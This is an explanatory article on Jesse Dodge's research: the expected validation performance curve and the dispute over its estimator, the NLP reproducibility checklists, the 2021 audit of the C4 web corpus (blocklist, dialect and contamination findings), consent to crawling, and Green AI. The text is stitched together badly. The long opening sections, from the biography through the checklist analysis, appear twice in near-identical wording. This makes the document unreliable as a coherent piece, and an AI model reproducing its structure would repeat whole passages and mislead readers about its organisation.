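# Jesse Dodge on training-data documentation, Green AI and open language models

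## Jesse Dodge and his case for reporting how research was done

Jesse Dodge is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Much of his work concerns how AI researchers run and write up their experiments. He argues that people who publish a result should also disclose the experiments they ran, the text they trained on and the energy they used. He has made this case in papers on experimental reporting, in a 2021 audit of the web corpus C4, in "Green AI" (a paper on the cost of computing), and through OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases with their training data.

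Dodge completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2020 under Noah Smith, who has co-written many of his papers since. He had joined Ai2 in 2019 and stayed until 2025, by the end as a senior research scientist leading the evaluation team for OLMo. He then became a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. His share in the work varies widely, from first author of the early papers on reporting to one of 43 authors on the first OLMo paper.

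### How a language model gets made

A language model learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. Software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training, which is further training on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks where a computer can check the result.

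Researchers also have to choose the hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training starts. One example is the learning rate, which governs how far the parameters move at each step. Theory gives limited guidance, so researchers train the model several times with different values and keep the run that scores best on validation data, which they hold back from training. They then measure that run once on a separate test set and report the test score in the paper.

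The developer decides how much of this outsiders can see. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but its training data may be secret. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and evaluation tools. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) put most earlier "open" releases in the first group because those releases included only the parameters and the code to run the model. With these you can use the model and even retrain it for your own purposes, but you can't check whether its training data contained questions from a test it passed.

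### What a best score leaves out

Dodge's argument starts with hyperparameter trials. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), written while he was a doctoral student and an intern at Ai2, argues that researchers who report only the score of their best run hide how many runs they needed to find it. A reader who sees only that one method scored 80 and another 90 cannot tell whether the second is better or whether its inventors tried more settings.

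The remedy they proposed uses results that researchers already have. Suppose a team has trained a model $B$ times with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept all $B$ validation scores. The team can then estimate the best score it would have reached, on average, with any number of trials $n$ up to $B$. Dodge and his co-authors call this the expected validation performance, and they want it published as a curve, with $n$ running from 1 to $B$.

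The derivation is short. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtract the probability that all $n$ fall strictly below $v$, and what remains is the probability that the best score is exactly $v$. Weighting each possible score by that probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right).$$

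The estimate of $P(V \le v)$ is the share of the $B$ observed trials that scored $v$ or less, so it requires no extra training.

A hypothetical example shows what the curve adds. Model A scores 80 whatever its settings. Model B is sensitive to its settings, and each trial scores 90 with probability 0.2 and 70 otherwise. The formula gives B an expected best score of $70 \times 0.8^n + 90 \times (1 - 0.8^n) = 90 - 20 \times 0.8^n$. That is 74 after one trial, 79.8 after three and 81.8 after four, so A leads up to three trials and B leads from four. A lab that ran twenty trials of each would almost certainly report, accurately, best scores of 90 for B and 80 for A. A reader who could run only two trials would have a 36% chance of getting 90 from B, and would do better on average with A.

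Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The best CNN got 40.5% right and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so the CNN would be judged better by the usual practice. With fewer than about ten trials, though, logistic regression had the higher expected score. It also trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the CNN took 39 seconds on a graphics card (GPU).

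They then tested a published conclusion that Smith had co-written. Earlier in 2019 he and two colleagues had found that ELMo, a system for representing words in context, works better if researchers leave its representations frozen than if they keep training them on the new task. Dodge's team found the same for computing budgets between roughly six hours and a day, but further training worked better with ten days. With under two hours, the older GloVe word vectors, which need less computing, worked better than either approach.

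The curve can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much tuning a published score would take. For BiDAF, a well-known question-answering model, the expected best score reached the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on a GPU. In their introduction, Dodge and colleagues treat this as the budget that the BiDAF team used and did not report. That seems too strong, since Dodge and colleagues also suspect that the team tuned by hand, guided by experience. The 18 days are better read as the time an outsider would need to match the score by random search, which is arguably more useful for a reader to know.

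The paper acknowledges that counting trials does not make a comparison fair. Different models have different ranges of settings to search. Researchers also know from years of use which settings work well for popular models, and trial counts leave out that earlier work. The mathematics also assumes independent random trials, so it does not cover hand tuning. A claim that one model is better still holds if that model wins with a smaller tuning budget, because more tuning for the winner would not reverse the result. If the model with the larger budget wins, it is unclear whether the model or the budget made the difference.

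The curve has another limit, which matters more now than it did in 2019. It suits experiments that take seconds or hours, but nobody pretrains a large language model fifty times at random settings to draw one. For models of that size, only the request to disclose the trial runs still applies.

### A dispute about the estimator

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) rebutted the 2019 estimate in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proving that it is biased and comes out too low on average. This happens because plugging in the observed shares amounts to drawing $n$ scores from the $B$ results with replacement, so the same poor trial can appear twice in a sample and take the place of a good one. They derived an unbiased alternative, equivalent to drawing without replacement, and found that confidence intervals built on the original estimate were poor.

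Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the bias but replied that it is only part of the error. An estimator can be right on average and still be far from the true value in any given experiment. The standard measure of both problems is the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. They simulated 10,000 sets of 30 trials each and compared their own estimator with the unbiased one and a new one built for the comparison.

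| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2019) | Somewhat too low | Middle | Lowest |
| Unbiased (2020) | None | Highest | Higher than the original's |
| New (2021) | Furthest too low | Lowest | Higher than the original's |

In a second experiment, with real models, the team ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a simpler linear model, and the CNN clearly did better. They then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those trials and counted how often each estimator would have led a researcher to pick the wrong model. The unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice most often, and the team recommended keeping the original estimator.

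The reply is convincing about variance, but this second test is narrower than it looks. Dodge and colleagues compared the models only at the end of the curve, where $n = B$. There is only one way to choose 30 trials out of 30, so the unbiased estimate there equals the best observed score. The test therefore measured how unreliable the best score alone is for comparing two models, which was the complaint made in 2019. It is less informative about the middle of the curve. With 100 trials the estimators nearly coincide, so the choice between them matters mainly to people who have run a few dozen trials or fewer.

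### From a paper to a form

*Show Your Work* ended with a checklist that built on one Joelle Pineau had introduced for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. To see how much of it researchers already reported, Dodge's team read 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 edition of EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Code was available for 30%, and no paper covered every item.

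Dodge turned the list into the NLP Reproducibility Checklist. Four conferences in 2020 and 2021 required authors to fill it in to submit a paper, and authors have completed it for more than 10,000 submissions. They had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as "Number of hyperparameter search trials". The checklist works only as a reminder, since a "no" did not disqualify anyone.

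The main evidence on whether the checklist changed what people report comes from Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*. Dodge created the checklist, so he was helping to evaluate his own work. The three analysed 10,405 checklist responses and compared the accepted papers with the 50 from 2018. Eight of the ten items they could compare had become more common. But in 2018 researchers had read the papers themselves, while the later figures rely on what authors said about their own papers. Magnusson and colleagues warn that the later figures are probably too high.

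Among accepted papers, 47.5% claimed a link to code, compared with 30% in 2018. But at NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions included code according to their authors, and only 27.7% did when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. Applying the same discount, Magnusson and colleagues put the true rate at perhaps 32.8%, which would remove most of the gain. However, the comparison may understate the gain, because the forms were filled in at submission, when many authors had yet to release anything, while the 2018 sample consisted of finished papers. I think reporting probably improved, but nobody has measured by how much. The gain seems to have come all at once, because answers barely changed between the four conferences.

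## Jesse Dodge and his case for reporting how research was done

Jesse Dodge is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Much of his work concerns how AI researchers run and report their experiments. He has repeatedly argued that people who publish a result should also publish the experiments behind it, the text they trained on and the energy they used. He makes this case in papers on experimental reporting, in a 2021 audit of the web corpus C4, and in "Green AI", a paper on the cost of computing. He has also pursued it through OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases together with their training data.

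Dodge completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in spring 2020 under Noah Smith, who has co-written many of his papers. He worked at Ai2 from 2019 to 2025, and by the end was a senior research scientist who had led the evaluation team for OLMo. He then became a research scientist in Meta Superintelligence Labs. His share in the work varies, from first author of the early papers on reporting to one of 43 authors on the first OLMo paper.

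### How a language model gets made

A language model learns from a collection of text called a training corpus. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the (often billions of) numbers that determine its output, to make the right tokens slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training, which is further training on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on tasks where a computer can check the result.

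Researchers also have to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that stay fixed during training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Theory gives limited guidance, so researchers train the model several times with different values and keep the run that scores best on validation data, which they hold back from training. They then measure that run on a separate test set and report the test score in the paper.

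The developer decides how much of this outsiders can see. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data may be secret. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data, code and evaluation tools. In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) describe most earlier releases as open-weight, providing the weights and the code to run them. With those, you can use the model and even retrain it for your own purposes, but you cannot check whether its training data contained the questions from a test it passed.

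### What a best score leaves out

Dodge's argument starts with hyperparameter trials. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), written while he was a doctoral student and an intern at Ai2, argues that researchers who report only their best run's score hide how many runs they needed to find it. If one method scores 80 and another 90, a reader cannot tell whether the second is better or its inventors simply tried more settings.

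Their proposed remedy uses results that researchers already have. Suppose a team has trained a model $B$ times with randomly chosen hyperparameters and kept all $B$ validation scores. For any $n$ up to $B$, the team can then estimate the best score it would have reached, on average, in $n$ trials. Dodge and his co-authors call this the expected validation performance, and they want researchers to publish it as a curve for $n$ from 1 to $B$.

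The derivation is short. The best of $n$ independent trials is at most $v$ only if every one of them is at most $v$, which has probability $P(V \le v)^n$. Subtract the probability that all $n$ fall strictly below $v$, and what remains is the probability that the best score is exactly $v$. Weighting each possible score by that probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n \right).$$

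The estimate of $P(V \le v)$ is the share of the $B$ observed trials that scored $v$ or less, so it requires no extra training.

Suppose, as an invented example, that model A scores 80 whatever its settings. Model B's score depends on its settings, and each trial gives 90 with probability 0.2 and 70 otherwise. The formula gives B an expected best score of $70 \times 0.8^n + 90 \times (1 - 0.8^n) = 90 - 20 \times 0.8^n$. That is 74 after one trial, 79.8 after three and 81.8 after four, so A leads up to three trials and B leads from four. A lab that ran twenty trials of each would almost certainly publish, accurately, that B scored 90 and A scored 80. A reader who could run only two trials would have a 36% chance of seeing B score 90, and would do better on average with A.

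Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network (CNN) to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. The best CNN got 40.5% right on validation data and the best logistic regression 39.8%, so the CNN would be judged better by the usual practice. With fewer than about ten trials, though, logistic regression had the higher expected score. It also trained in 1.56 seconds on an ordinary processor, while the CNN took 39 seconds on a graphics card (GPU).

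They then re-examined one of Smith's own published conclusions. He and two colleagues had found that ELMo, a system for representing words in context, works better if researchers freeze its representations than if they keep training them on the new task. Dodge's team got the same result for computing budgets between roughly six hours and a day, but further training worked better with ten days, and the older GloVe word vectors beat both approaches with under two hours.

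Readers can also use the curve in reverse, to estimate how much tuning a published score would take. For BiDAF, a widely used question-answering model, the expected best score reached the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on a GPU. In their introduction, Dodge and colleagues treat this as the budget that BiDAF's authors used and did not report. That seems too strong, since they also suspect that BiDAF's authors drew on experience to tune the model by hand. It is safer to read the 18 days as the time someone new to the model would expect to need to match the score by random search, which is arguably what a reader needs to know.

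Dodge and his co-authors acknowledge that counting trials does not make a comparison fair. Models differ in the range of settings to search, and researchers have learned over years of use where the good settings lie for popular models, work that trial counts leave out. The mathematics also requires independent random trials, which rules out hand tuning. Even so, if a model with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, the claim stands, because more tuning for the winner would not reverse the result. If the model with the large budget wins, the comparison cannot show whether the model or the budget was responsible.

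The curve is also impractical for large language models, since nobody pretrains one fifty times at random settings. It suits experiments that take seconds or hours. For large models, only the request to disclose the trial runs still applies.

### A dispute about the estimator

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the 2019 estimate is biased and comes out too low on average. Plugging in the observed shares amounts to drawing $n$ scores from the $B$ results with replacement, so the same poor trial can be drawn twice and take the place of a good one. Tang's team derived an unbiased alternative, equivalent to drawing without replacement. They also found that the original estimator gave poor confidence intervals.

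In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that their estimator was biased but replied that bias is only part of the error. An estimator can be right on average and still be far from the truth in any given experiment. The standard measure of both problems is the mean squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Dodge and colleagues simulated 10,000 sets of 30 trials and compared three estimators: their own, the unbiased one, and a new one they derived by changing the sampling assumptions again.

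| Estimator | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2019) | Somewhat too low | Middle | Lowest |
| Unbiased (2020) | None | Highest | Above the original's |
| New (2021) | Furthest too low | Lowest | Above the original's |

In a second experiment, with real models, the team ran 100 trials each of a CNN and a linear model. The CNN was ahead at every budget. They then repeatedly drew 15 to 30 of those trials and counted how often each estimator would have led a researcher to choose the wrong model. The unbiased estimator did worst, and the team recommended keeping the original one.

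The reply is convincing about variance, but this second test is narrower than it looks. Dodge and colleagues compared the models only at the end of the curve, where $n = B$. There is only one way to choose 30 trials out of 30, so the unbiased estimate there equals the best observed score. They therefore measured how unreliable a bare maximum is for comparing two models, which was the complaint made in 2019. The middle of the curve remains less clear. With 100 trials the three estimators nearly coincide, so the choice among them matters mainly to people who have run a few dozen trials or fewer.

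### From a paper to a form

*Show Your Work* ended with a checklist that built on one from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. To see how much of it researchers already reported, Dodge's team read 50 randomly chosen papers from the 2018 edition of EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched. Code was available for 30%, and no paper covered every item.

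Dodge turned the list into the NLP Reproducibility Checklist. Four conferences in 2020 and 2021 required authors to fill it in when submitting a paper, and authors completed it for more than 10,000 submissions. The form was only a reminder. Authors had to answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as the number of hyperparameter trials, but they could answer "no".

The main evidence on whether the checklist changed what people report comes from Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*. Dodge created the checklist, so he was helping to evaluate his own work. They analysed 10,405 responses and compared the accepted papers with the 50 from 2018. Eight of the ten items they could compare had become more common. But the 2018 figures came from researchers reading the papers, while the later ones came from authors describing their own papers, and Magnusson and colleagues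 warn that these are probably too high.

Among accepted papers, 47.5% claimed a link to code, compared with 30% in 2018, but such claims may be inflated. At NeurIPS 2019, the share of submissions with code was 38.8% by the authors' account but 27.7% when at least one reviewer checked. Magnusson and colleagues applied the same discount and put the true rate at perhaps 32.8%, which would erase most of the gain. However, the comparison may understate the improvement, because authors filled in the forms at submission, when many had yet to release anything, while the 2018 sample consisted of finished papers. Reporting probably did improve, but nobody has established by how much. The gain seems to have come all at once, because answers barely changed between the four conferences.

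Submissions with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors answered dishonestly, and infer that reviewers judged the papers and ignored the checklist answers. At the two conferences where reviewers were asked, about 77% called the checklist somewhat or very useful.

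The study also found that the 44.5% of submissions that collected new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest, and reviewers gave them lower scores for reproducibility. The checklist had only one item on how authors collected new data, so it could not show why. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge asked for more questions on data, and for conferences to publish the answers.

### The box-ticking objection

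The successor form, the Responsible NLP Checklist, which Dodge helped create, covers ethics as well as reproducibility. Authors fill it in when they submit to ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system of the main NLP conferences. Its 23 questions cover experiments, risks, licences, privacy, the treatment of human annotators and the use of AI assistants. The form still addresses Dodge's original concern, but in less detail than the 2019 list did. Authors must say whether they discuss their hyperparameter search and whether a reported number is a maximum, a mean or a single run. The current form no longer has the 2019 list's separate lines for the number of trials and the expected-performance curve.

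EMNLP published the completed forms for its 2025 papers, which let outsiders test the suspicion that authors treat them as a formality. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 1,809 forms from the main track and found much to support that suspicion. In 281 forms (15.5%) the answers contradicted each other, with authors denying that they had used or created any data, code or models and then confirming that they had documented them. Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to them must explain why, but 44.9% of those explanations were blank or at most ten words long. By their count, 53% of authors skipped the question about the risks of their work.

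Word counts are a crude test, as Jinnath and Zhao concede, since a short explanation can be a good one. The differences between questions are more informative. Authors did best on the experimental items, which descend from Dodge's list, answering "yes" more often and explaining their "no" answers better. They neglected the ethics questions most. These results are only mildly encouraging for the reproducibility half of the form, because the study did not check whether the "yes" answers were true. An easy way to find out would be to repeat the 2018 exercise and have people check a random sample of papers against the list.

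Dodge has since backed a remedy that does not depend on authors reporting on their own work. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), including Dodge, argue that peer reviewers let through misleading, flawed and perhaps fraudulent work and that machine learning conferences have no robust process for correcting it. They want a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where researchers could earn a respectable publication by showing that an earlier paper was wrong. In a sample submission, they challenge a paper that ICLR, another leading conference, selected for an oral presentation in 2025.

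## The 2021 audit of C4, a web text corpus

The reproducibility checklists dealt mainly with experiments and included little about the text a model learns from. Dodge turned to that text in 2021 as first author of an audit of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers had built to train the language model T5. Google released the scripts for making C4 but not the corpus, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a copy online for anyone to download and examined its contents in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

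C4 comes from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages. Simple rules deleted lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or with "lorem ipsum" placeholder text. Other filters dropped pages that an automatic detector rated less than 99% likely to be English, and pages containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

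The team hosted three versions, so that others could see what the filters had removed:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, otherwise unfiltered | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters (C4 itself) | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist took out under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these figures a blocked document averaged about 1,400 tokens and a surviving one about 430, which makes sense, since a longer text has more chances to contain a listed word. (The paper's introduction speaks of more than 365 million "domains", but its own table shows that these are documents, each the text of one web address.)

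Dodge and colleagues argue that documentation of a web corpus should cover its metadata, the text it includes and the text its makers excluded.

### Where the pages came from

The largest source in C4 by tokens is patents.google.com, which surprised the team. News sites and Wikipedia also rank high. US military websites supplied 33.9 million tokens, about 0.02% of the corpus. The team dated pages by when the Internet Archive first captured them, and estimated that 92% were written between 2011 and 2019. The Archive had only about 65% of the addresses, and it sometimes captures a page many months after publication.

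The team traced 175,000 randomly chosen pages to the servers that hosted them and found that 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers, but India had only 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, or about 27 pages.

But a server's location is a weak guide to who wrote a page, since a newspaper in Lagos may well rent space in a Virginia data center. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), a study with Dodge as last author, instead used what the creators of 10.3 million websites wrote about themselves on their "about" pages. The software could assign a country to 63.2% of the sites, and India came third, behind the US and Britain. The study used later snapshots than C4 and included only sites with an "about" page, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable. Still, counting servers probably makes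 the English-language web look more American than it is.

### What the text contains

More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require a language other than English, such as Japan's, and Google translates such patents by machine. That share is an upper limit on the machine-translated patents, because many offices also accept human translations. Many older patents were scanned first, so the translation software worked from text that already contained misread words. C4 was meant to hold natural English, but part of its largest source was machine output, three years before ChatGPT made such text common.

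The team also looked for benchmark contamination, meaning test questions or answers that appear in the training corpus. They searched C4 for exact matches with the test sets of well-known benchmarks, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. Leaked answers are more serious than leaked questions, because a model can score well by reproducing the answers from memory. For tests that required a model to write text, such as a summary, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference answers were in C4. If only the question has leaked, the model still has to work out the answer, but having seen the question may make the task easier. Between 1.8% and 53.6% of the questions were in C4.

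Both ends of that second range come from one benchmark, QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a given sentence answers a given question. The sentences come from Wikipedia, as does a good deal of C4, so their 53.6% match rate mostly reflects Wikipedia's presence in the corpus. The questions, which are what make QNLI a test, matched only 1.8% of the time.

Exact matching misses a question that someone has paraphrased or even slightly edited, so the true overlap may be higher. It also counts short sentences that appear in the corpus by chance. Single-sentence answers matched more often than longer ones, perhaps because of chance as well as leakage.

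In a third test, for bias, the team gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, 294,000 questions that had no right answer. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take a class together, and the model has to pick which of them was a bad driver. UnifiedQA linked "Jewish" with the positive option 67.1% of the time, the highest rate among 15 ethnicities, and "Arab" 37.0% of the time, the second lowest. The team then counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mention either group. The positive share was 73.2% for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab".

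Dodge and colleagues say this does not establish a causal link, and the evidence is weaker than the 7.5-point gap suggests. With two other word lists, the gap shrank to 1.4 and 2.0 points. They compared only two of the 15 groups, chosen because they were near the extremes, so the result doesn't show whether the wording of C4 tracks the model's bias across the other 13. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-answering data after C4, which could have contributed to its bias. The comparison between sources is more useful to someone building a corpus. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and absent in Al Jazeera's, where negative words outnumbered positive ones for both groups.

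### What the blocklist threw out

The team sorted 100,000 blocked documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but others dealt with medicine, law, religion or infant care, so the filter clearly blocked many documents that nobody had meant to remove.

Words for sexual orientations were especially likely to appear in blocked documents. The team read a sample of the blocked documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% of them, respectively, to be neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the sampled documents were therefore the kind the filter was meant to block, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

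The best-known finding concerns dialect. A classifier assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled, and the team compared the corpus with and without the blocklist. Take 1,000 documents of each kind that had passed all the other filters:

| Classified as | Removed by the blocklist | Left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 420 | 580 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 320 | 680 |
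| White-aligned English | 62 | 938 |

A collection that began with equal numbers would end up with 62 African American English documents for every 100 White-aligned ones.

These numbers are only as reliable as the classifier. Its makers trained it on 60 million tweets, using census data on the places the tweets came from, and web pages are not much like tweets. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, had three native speakers of African American English read C4 texts that the classifier had assigned to that dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts it rated 50–60% likely to be African American English, but in only 23.0% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms and the names of musicians such as Lil Wayne.

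This makes the 42% uncertain. If 400 of the 1,000 documents in the first row really are African American English, the 420 removals could include all of them or none. Deas and colleagues offer some further support for the audit. They ran a separate detector for grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all 17 features became rarer after the blocklist was applied. The direction of the finding is therefore probably right, but the size of the effect is unknown.

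The blocklist is also only a small part of why the dialect is scarce in C4. The same classifier assigns 0.07% of C4 documents to the dialect, and the share would be only 0.11% without the blocklist. Most of the shortfall arose earlier, in what the crawler collected and what the other filters let through.

### The case against blocklists

Dodge and colleagues recommend that people who build a web corpus report which sites the text came from, check it for benchmark contamination, measure its social biases and study what their filters removed. They also want a public place where users can report problems. They favor benchmark questions that people write from scratch, which are less likely to be on the web already. They advise against blocklists altogether, because whether a word is offensive depends on who uses it and where, and because hateful text often contains no listed word.

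The clusters of medical and legal pages show that a one-word rule is too crude. The team also expects models trained on such a corpus to work badly for the people whose text it lacks, but this is less certain because they did not train a model on each version of the corpus to test it.

Removing the blocklist would not end the problem either, because newer corpora often rely on software that scores each page for language or "quality", and these filters can also favor some groups' pages over others. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found 13 more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. Lucy and colleagues ran ten filters on the websites in their study. One, based on an approach from GPT-3, scored pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. Discarding the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages removed 33%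 of those by home inspectors, while pages by news correspondents and game developers scored well. A common language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe, partly because many pages in English also contain passages in another language.

The researchers had expected the filters to favor the polished prose of organizations, but found that pages by individuals were favored instead. They had also suspected a link between a country's wealth and its scores, but found no significant one.

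### Ten corpora and a searchable list

The C4 audit was a one-off study of a single corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), with Dodge as last author, turned much of it into reusable software built on two operations, counting and searching. To count, the software splits a corpus into pieces, tallies each one and adds up the results. When there are too many different items to keep in memory, as with every ten-word sequence in a corpus, it stores a short numerical code for each item, although two items will occasionally share a code. To search, it uses an index, like the one at the back of a book, to find every document containing a phrase.

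The team used these to run 16 analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents in RedPajama, a widely used open corpus, were exact copies of others, and so were about half the entries in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. C4 had no exact duplicates, because its makers had removed them, but it had large groups of pages generated from the same template. A string of ten question marks appears 9 million times in C4.

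The 2021 audit had left personal information to future work. Elazar and colleagues later estimated that C4 holds 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers. When they checked 100 matches of each kind by hand, 99 of the email addresses and 92 of the phone numbers were real. The method was much less accurate elsewhere. In LAION-2B-en, only 7% of the phone number matches were real.

To check for contamination, the researchers took 82 benchmarks whose questions have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences, and searched four corpora for single documents containing every part of a test example. Fifteen of the benchmarks had at least 5% of their test examples in one or more of the corpora. RedPajama contained the whole test set of COPA, a benchmark on cause and effect. The researchers describe the other 67 benchmarks as not found, but this is only partly reassuring because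 the search again relied on exact matching, which misses paraphrases. The team behind Dolma, Ai2's own training corpus, also used the tools to catch bugs in how it removed duplicates.

The Washington Post brought C4 to a much wider public in April 2023. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, two of the newspaper's journalists describe how they started with Ai2's list of the 1,000 largest domains, found that these supplied only 8% of the tokens, and asked for the rest. Ai2 sent all 15.7 million domains, an average of about 23 documents each. The journalists could categorize about two-thirds of the domains using data from the web analytics firm Similarweb. They also searched the text and got 72,000 hits for "swastika" and about 200 million for the copyright symbol.

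They also let readers look up any website. The programmer Willison (2023) found that his blog ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens. The lookup was perhaps the most direct result of the audit's call for domain lists, because it let site owners learn, without reading a research paper, whether a model had trained on their sites.

### Consent and disclosure

Later studies examined whether site owners had consented to their pages being included in such corpora. Owners can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt, and they can forbid copying in their terms of service. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, traced both over time for 14,000 domains behind C4 and two later corpora. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from domains whose robots.txt completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to 5–7%,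 and to more than 28% among C4's largest sources. Terms of service restricted about 45% of C4, plus or minus some 15 percentage points. *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, a 2025 study, extended this kind of audit to datasets of images and text.

Nearly all of these refusals came after Common Crawl collected C4's pages in 2019, so inspecting the corpus could not have revealed them. Whether they should apply to older copies is a policy decision. The developers of the language model Apertus decided that they should. According to *Apertus* (2025), they applied each site's January 2025 robots.txt to web data going back to 2013 and deleted the text it blocked. They kept the text if they could find no file.

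However, website owners do not always choose their own robots.txt settings. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five European countries and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, which had the highest rate, 78% of the opt-outs came from the template of one online-shop platform, which opts its shops out by default. Without those shops, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%.

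Lawenda also found a blind spot in audits of any corpus made from Common Crawl. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, 4.30% of the working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those that Common Crawl had recorded. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely get into its archive, so a list drawn from the archive misses many of the sites that opt out. Dodge and colleagues could study what C4's filters had excluded because the unfiltered snapshot still existed, but the archive has no copy of pages that the crawler never fetched.

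All these audits also require the corpus or at least a list of its sources, which most commercial developers keep secret. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The official template has sections on where the data came from, how the developer handled opt-outs and how it removed illegal content. These cover much of the audit's first level, metadata, but a developer could fill in every section without checking for benchmark contamination or finding out whose writing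 its filters had removed.

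## Green AI and the energy cost of training models

Dodge's early papers asked researchers to disclose how many trials they had run. In *Green AI* (2019), he and three colleagues at Ai2 argued that researchers should judge results by efficiency as well as accuracy. They asked researchers to disclose the cost of their computing too, and reviewers to give credit for lowering it. Roy Schwartz and Dodge contributed equally to the paper.

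"Green AI," a paper Dodge co-wrote, cites an estimate that the computing used to train leading deep learning models grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. It uses the term "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using massive computing power, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without more computing, and ideally with less. The paper raises concerns about both the climate and who gets to do research, since a student or a small university cannot pay for experiments on that scale. Its goal is to give "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" a chance of publishing at a top conference.

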